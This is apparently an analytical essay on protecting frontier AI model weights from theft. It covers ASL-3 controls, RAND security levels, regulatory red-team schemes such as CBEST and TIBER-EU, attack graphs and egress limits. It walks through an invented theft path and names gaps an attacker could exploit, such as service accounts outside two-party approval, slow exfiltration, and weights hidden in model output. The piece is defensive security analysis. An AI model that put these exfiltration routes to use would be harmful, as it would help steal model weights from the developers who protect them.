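- **Endpoint software control** restricts which programs can run on company devices.
- **Change management** adds reviews for some changes to code, including mandatory digital signatures. Claude helps to review routine changes.

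Anthropic had four certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and it drew on SP 800-53. It said outside auditors had examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles.

The ASL-3 standard requires independent validation of the threat model and risk assessment, "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls", and regular, broadly scoped testing by expert red teams. The sampling audit has the limits already described, but the red teams could find attack paths that it misses. Anthropic said it had used red team exercises to "discover control oversights", but it did not publish what the testers were trying to reach or how far they got.

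Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its plans. Exceptions and bypasses matter for attack paths because an attacker needs only the places where a control doesn't apply. Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning them, though outsiders can't tell how many there were or whether an attacker could have chained any two of them.

Anthropic also defined the limits of ASL-3 partly in terms of attack chains. The standard covers state-sponsored programmes if they use broad, untargeted techniques, described there as "not novel attack chains". It excludes states that specifically target the company, along with around ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new chains using zero-days. It covers ordinary criminal groups whatever route they take. If a criminal group stole the invented developer's weights through its build service,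 that would be a failure under a standard like this one, even though every control had worked. The estimate of ten groups dates from 2025 and is probably too low now, because AI has made it much cheaper to find and exploit flaws.

### What ten listed controls can tell a reader

In February 2026, Anthropic said that the lists of required controls in earlier versions of its policy had been "overly rigid". It kept the general aims of ASL-3 and described ten notable controls as examples of how it pursued them. For anyone concerned about attack paths, an aim such as protecting weights from most attackers is more relevant than any list of controls, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

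The August 2026 Risk Report lists the same ten controls. Suppose the invented developer adopted all of them.

| Control | What it does | Effect on the invented path |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow down large transfers out of sensitive environments | Delay the upload, if the limits cover build machines |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | Blocks the path if it also covers requests from software |
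| Binary allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run on employees' devices | Little, because the edit needs no new program on the laptop |
| Hardware security keys | Prevent fake login pages from capturing usable credentials | Make the phishing step much harder |
| Device authorisation | Admits only approved company devices to systems with weights | None on a request that comes from the build service |
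| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Block the upload, if they distinguish customers' accounts |
| Hourly re-authentication | Limits how long a stolen privileged cloud session lasts | Little, if a single edit is enough |
| Network segmentation | Separates more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | None, if evaluation jobs need the connection |
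| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | May reveal the edit or the upload |
| Network source policies | Reject privileged requests from unapproved locations | None, because the request comes from an approved one |

These controls would make the invented developer considerably safer. Either two-party approval or the storage restrictions could close the attack path completely on its own. A reader can therefore infer from the list that the company has considered several stages of an attack and has more than one control that could stop a theft.

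The reader can't resolve the "if"s in the table, which concern what each control covers, such as whether two-party approval applies to software as well as to people. Anthropic described that control in 2025 as applying to "any employee needing access to model weights", and a service account isn't an employee. The company may well have a separate rule for service accounts, but the reader can't tell from a public summary.

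The list also doesn't show what the controls have in common. Hardware keys, device authorisation, two-party approval and hourly re-authentication all concern identity, and in many companies they would all rely on one sign-in system. A failure in that system could then cause all four to fail.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* redacts the caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify which six. If a reader's confidence depends on three particular controls, and the redacted caveats were distributed at random, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the three had a caveat the reader couldn't see. Almost any outside argument about an attack path would therefore rest on incomplete information. The hidden caveats might be minor, so the 97% is not the probability that a control fails.

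Anthropic has a reasonable motive for the redactions, because a list of gaps in its controls would help an attacker plan a route. The data behind any attack graph would help an attacker in the same way. People who can see the unredacted details therefore have to do the analysis, and outsiders have to decide whether to trust them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the risk report. thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August edition, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

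The controls in the August document were still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel chains of zero-days. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The company said no frontier AI developer, itself included, could yet defend against such attackers.

It also expected the problem to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security, models improve faster than defences, and weights become more attractive to steal as companies restrict other ways of copying a model's abilities. The providers are particularly relevant to audits, since each new one adds a boundary where an assessment may stop.

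### RAND's levels and the reviews of December 2026

An auditor could easily turn RAND's security levels into another checklist, marking off the measures recommended for SL3 and declaring that a developer had reached it. RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance regime, and it chose the measures mainly by considering attack vectors one at a time.

A developer with every SL3 measure in place might therefore still be vulnerable to a criminal group that found a path between them. An audit could also wrongly fault a developer that lacks one measure but has closed the relevant path some other way. The requirement for independent layers is especially hard to check, because an auditor who finds two layers has not shown that they fail independently.

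On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that used RAND's scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) said the reviews placed both companies at or just below level three of five. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) said the companies could cope with routine attacks but remained exposed to advanced espionage by states such as China.

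Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more to protect themselves and should be required to. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

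Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments. According to Faisal, it objected that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious objection to any precise rating, because a reviewer without that access can't see who may edit which jobs, what each service account can read or which exceptions are still open, and so can't trace an attack path or rule one out. The rating could be too high or too low. A single level for a whole company also hides differences within it, such as those between the main store of weights and a partner's copy.

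The objection matters less for the main conclusion, that neither company could reliably keep out a capable state. Anthropic had said much the same about itself in August, with full knowledge of its own systems.

Whether Anthropic meets SL3 is harder to say. RAND's SL3 includes criminal groups and insiders with real access, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. A company could meet all its own ASL-3 commitments and still fall somewhat short of RAND's SL3, so "at or just below" is consistent with what Anthropic has published. To settle it, someone with inside access would have to find out whether an insider or a criminal group could steal the weights.

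## Testing for paths and cutting them

Testers can look for a path to the weights by trying to steal them. Financial regulators have long used tests of this kind. British regulators have run the CBEST scheme since 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) maintains a similar one, TIBER-EU, which authorities across the EU can adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for many large financial firms. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), significant institutions must be tested at least every three years.

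*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed DORA rules. In it, the European Commission observes that ordinary penetration tests often examine "a single system or environment in isolation" and don't assess a full attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology.

### How a goal-directed test works

At the start of a DORA test, an outside company studies who might attack the firm and proposes scenarios, and the firm chooses at least three. Each scenario describes an attacker and sets "flags", the targets the testers try to reach. At the invented developer, the attacker might be a criminal group. To avoid putting real weights at risk, the flag could be a dummy file in the weight store, as large as a real model, which the testers have to copy to a machine outside the network.

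The firm then decides what to give the testers at the start, which might be nothing, some internal documents or a working account. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), firms gain more from a test when they share more relevant information, as long as an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time.

From there, the testers may take any route their rules allow. They work on live systems for at least 12 weeks, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) lets them improvise when the plan fails. Only a small control team at the firm knows about the test, because security staff who expected an attack would be unusually alert.

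The plan divides each attack into getting in, moving through and getting out. For the invented developer, these stages are the phishing, the build job that reads the weight store, and the upload. If the testers get stuck, perhaps because a defence has worked, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as the access they need for the next stage. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* calls this "de-chaining" the attack path. For example, if the engineer ignores every phishing message for four weeks, the control team could let the testers use the engineer's laptop. The testers could then try the build service, and the test report would still record that the phishing failed.

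Without leg-ups (help getting past a control), a strong first control could keep testers from finding any of the weaknesses behind it. But testers who needed help with the first layer may be less skilled than attackers who beat it unaided, so the second layer may look stronger than it is.

After the test, the testers report which flags they reached and which paths worked or failed. The defenders then list what they detected at each step, with the matching log entries, and the two teams replay the attack together. This can reveal, for instance, that the edit to the build job raised an alert that nobody read. The firm must also identify the root cause of each finding. At the invented developer, that would be the build service's access to the weights (S) rather than the particular edit the testers made.

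Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU has a pass mark. This seems wise, because a firm that could fail would have a reason to make the test easy. Even so, the Bank of England asks testers to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm has excluded vulnerable systems or warned its security staff.

### What the Bank of England found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which it counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Several of the weaknesses that testers exploited resemble links in the invented developer's path:

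- Some firms put too few restrictions on administrator and service accounts.
- Some didn't separate development systems from the production systems that run their business.
- Some were poor at detecting stolen data on its way out, or malicious activity inside seemingly legitimate traffic.

Other weaknesses were plain failures, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, and help desks that did little or nothing to check who was calling. Staff at some firms routinely kept passwords in spreadsheets or open file shares. The documented attacks described earlier had a similar mix of plain failures and overly broad permissions.

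The Bank does not say how many tests reached their flags or which weaknesses joined into a single path. It also does not say how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 469 successes.

The findings seem to recur. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* said that its results "again" highlighted the importance of basic security practices. The tested firms may differ from year to year, so this doesn't show that individual firms failed to improve. But the Bank also warned in 2025 that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. If the invented developer responded to a test by resetting the engineer's password, the attack path would remain open even though the finding had been closed.

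### Starting outside or inside

A test from outside shows how hard it is to get in but may reveal little about what happens next. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 28% chance of taking over the engineer's or the contractor's account. If testers had the same chance and received no leg-ups, about 72% of outside tests would end before anyone tried the build service. The developer would then get a reassuring report with no evidence about the rest of the path.

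The alternative is to assume the attacker already has a foothold and give the testers an ordinary account or laptop. The foreword to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends simulating malicious insiders and compromised suppliers because this tests controls inside the network, "where defences may be less concentrated". For these scenarios, the Bank suggests using real user profiles and live devices to make the simulation more realistic and less likely to attract the security team's attention.

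For an AI developer with limited time, starting inside is probably better. Testers with the contractor's account could read the build jobs on the first day. But such a test can't measure how easily an attacker would get the account, and its result depends heavily on which account the testers receive, since a receptionist's account might offer no path to the weights even when the contractor's does. The developer could use an attack graph to pick several accounts with different permissions, and test its phishing defences separately.

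### What a failed attempt shows

If the testers don't reach the target, a path may still exist. Suppose the developer thinks beforehand that there is a 50% chance of a path, and that the testers would find an existing path 60% of the time. After a failed test, the probability that a path exists is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

A second test by the same team would help less than the first did, because a path the team missed once is probably one it finds hard to see. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments, partly to vary the methods.

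Time also limits these tests. Under the European Commission's rules, an external team must have at least three members, so the smallest permitted test, at 12 weeks, amounts to about 36 person-weeks of active work. RAND's SL4 attacker has 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, roughly 144 times as much. AI can speed up the testers' search, but attackers can use it too. Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't bribe or threaten an employee, and a CBEST test may leave out physical attacks. To compensate, the Bank of England asks testers what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources.

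Exclusions can matter more than time, because they may remove from the test a link that the whole path depends on. OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded tests against its community forum, where rootxharsh and colleagues began their route to the company's code. The exclusion was understandable, since Discourse hosted the forum and a company can't freely invite strangers to attack somebody else's servers. Discourse had its own programme for reporting flaws, and the researchers used it. But separate programmes for the forum and OpenAI's services don't necessarily give anyone permission to test the route between them.

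A test can respect an exclusion like this by treating the excluded system as already compromised. OpenAI could have set up a copy of the forum with the same sign-in connection, given testers full control of it, and asked which accounts they could take over. The testers might then have found the sign-in flaw without touching Discourse's servers.

The European Commission requires firms to list all their critical functions and explain why they left any out of the test, which makes exclusions easier to see. When several firms share a test of a common technology supplier, at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems.

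### Combining a graph, a red team and a written argument

An attack graph can cover far more paths than a red team has time to try, but it leaves out any step that nobody wrote a rule for. A red team can find such steps, but its failure to find a path is only weak evidence that none exists. An auditor could use both to support what safety engineers call an assurance case, in this instance a written argument that every path to the weights is blocked.

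Suppose the invented developer has moved weight access from the general build account to a new one that runs only evaluation jobs. Its argument might make three claims:

1. Only the evaluation account can read the weights.
2. Only four people can change what that account runs, and every change needs a second person's approval.
3. Nobody else can gain control of the account.

The weight store's access list is evidence for the first claim, and the build service's settings are evidence for the second. The third is the hardest to support. The auditor would use the graph to look for other ways to control the account, then ask the red team to find one that the graph had missed. The red team might discover that whoever administers the evaluation machines can also use the account. The auditor would add that rule to the graph and recalculate it, since the rule might open paths elsewhere. The developer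 would then have to close the new path or withdraw the third claim.

CBEST already partly does this. The Bank of England expects the test plan to state the prerequisites, target and success criteria for each step of an attack, and it recommends attack diagrams. The prerequisites and success criteria are close to the preconditions and postconditions in an attack graph. However, the plan covers only the chosen scenarios.

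The three parts of a combined audit need different access to the developer's systems.

| Part | Access it needs | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack graph | Read-only copies of permissions, group memberships, build settings, network rules and exceptions, including those held by cloud providers | That the rules include every step an attacker could take |
| Red team | Authority to attack live systems, starting accounts, a control team, and consent from suppliers | That no path exists |
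| Written argument | The results of the other two, the register of accepted risks, and interviews with every team that owns a link | That its assumptions are true |

The auditor should analyse the graph on the developer's machines and take away only the conclusions, to keep the graph's data from attackers. The auditor also needs authority to question several teams about one path, but does not need a copy of the weights.

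The graph is also useful between tests. The ECB treats an interval of three years as normal because the tests are expensive. A harmful permission that appears at a random point in that interval would exist for a year and a half, on average, before the next test. A program could recalculate the graph every night.

### Cutting at S or X

Once the developer knows where the paths run, it has to decide where to cut them. The invented developer's two choke points are the build service's access to the weights (S), which would take ten days of work to remove, and the route out through the storage provider (X), which would take twenty.

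To remove S, the developer would create the separate evaluation account described above. The engineer and the contractor could still edit ordinary build jobs. From then on, the evaluation staff would have to wait for someone to approve their changes. The main danger is that the list of people who may edit evaluation jobs gradually grows until it includes the engineer and the contractor again.

To remove X, the developer would have to stop uploads to strangers' accounts while still allowing uploads to its own. It could send all uploads through an internal gateway that writes only to the company's account. Staff who exchange files with customers through the provider would need another method, which might be a greater burden in the long run than the twenty days of work. The gateway would block every path that ends with an upload to a stranger's account, including paths the developer hasn't discovered.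 It would also protect data other than weights, but it wouldn't block other ways out of the network.

S looks like the better first cut because it takes half as much work and removes access that most build jobs never needed. If the developer has thirty days, it should make both cuts, so that a mistake in one doesn't reopen the path.

A developer could also stop giving evaluation jobs the weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't need flexible access to read its full weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. An evaluation job could send questions to a running model and receive only its answers. Some research, such as work that examines a model's internal calculations, would still need closer access.

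### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

Because weights are large, a developer can also protect them by limiting how quickly data leaves the network. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the number of seconds needed to copy it out is 8 trillion divided by the limit in bits per second.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to copy one terabyte | Time if the thief first shrinks it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
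| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The last column matters because a thief can store the weights less precisely, which makes the files much smaller but somewhat lowers the model's quality. The table also assumes the thief has only one route. With ten routes at 10 megabits per second each, a full terabyte would leave in about 22 hours, so the developer has to limit the total rate as well as the rate of each connection. The limit also has to cover every place the weights can go. If it covers the weight store but not the build machines, the thief can copy the weights to a build machine and upload them from there at full speed.

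A network limit also has no effect on physical removal. A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket.

Even a slow transfer will finish unless somebody notices and stops it. Microsoft took about seven weeks to detect Midnight Blizzard. For one terabyte to take that long to transfer, the limit would have to be about 1.9 megabits per second, or under 0.5 if the thief compressed the files to a quarter of their size. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because a large, continuous upload should be easier to notice than an intruder reading email. But a patient attacker could stay well below the limit to avoid attention.

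Customers' traffic makes a low limit harder to set. At four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 310,000 tokens per second. But if a developer's models wrote a trillion tokens a day, they would send out four terabytes of text, more than enough to hide one terabyte of weights disguised as answers. The developer could set a separate limit for each server or customer, but an attacker who controlled many of them could send out part of the weights through each.

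In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and more experimental than many of its other controls. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. It also reported that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, a benefit that doesn't depend on the speed of a theft. At the invented developer, the same exercise might lead someone to ask why build machines can upload files to any customer of the storage provider.

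### Fewer identities, second approvals and isolation

Reducing the number of identities that can read the weights gives an attacker fewer targets. If each identity has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker gets at least one is 63% with 100 identities and about 10% with ten. The count has to include everyone who can instruct a service account. The invented developer's access list might contain only S, but if 50 people can edit build jobs, an attacker has at least 50 accounts to try.

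Two-person approval helps when several people do need access. Suppose 20 people can read the weights, and each account again has a 1% chance of compromise. If any one of them can act alone, an attacker has an 18% chance of success. If each request needs approval from another member of the group, the attacker must control two accounts, and the chance falls to 1.7%. That is still far higher than the 0.01% given by multiplying 1% by 1%, because compromising any of the 190 possible pairs is enough. If all 20 people use the same sign-in service, an attacker who controls that service can both make and approve a request.

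The second person also has to understand the request. A malicious edit to a build job can look routine, especially to a reviewer who approves dozens a week. Two-person approval is therefore more useful when few requests need it, which is another reason to give most build jobs no access to the weights.

The strictest option is to keep the weights on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. Anthropic said this may eventually be necessary and that its bandwidth limits are a step in that direction. A developer could air-gap its unreleased models and main weight store, but the copies that answer customers would still need some connection. An air-gapped network also needs software updates, which an attacker might tamper with, and people who can enter the building.

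### Why a choke point concentrates risk

Several of these designs send every request for the weights through one place, where the developer can concentrate its best controls and monitoring. Whether this reduces risk depends partly on the developer's previous setup. If five stores each hold a copy of the same model, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of breaching each one, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of obtaining the model. Keeping a single copy reduces that to 2%.

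If the five stores hold five different models, moving them all into one store with the same 2% yearly chance of a breach leaves the average at 0.1 stolen models a year. But the attacker would now get all five models or none. The chance of a breach might also rise above 2%, because attackers would have more reason to put effort into breaking into the combined store and to bribe or threaten its administrators. The developer therefore has to protect the combined store better than it protected any of the five.

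A choke point can also fail because people need a way around it. If the only gateway to the weights breaks down, evaluations stop and customers may lose service, so staff will probably want an emergency route. Unless that route has equally strong controls, it becomes the easiest path to the weights.

The developer can limit the damage by keeping the next control on the path independent of the gateway. An attacker who took over the weight store would then still need a separate way past the egress filter. The choke point is also a good place to start a red team test, with the testers acting as one of its administrators.
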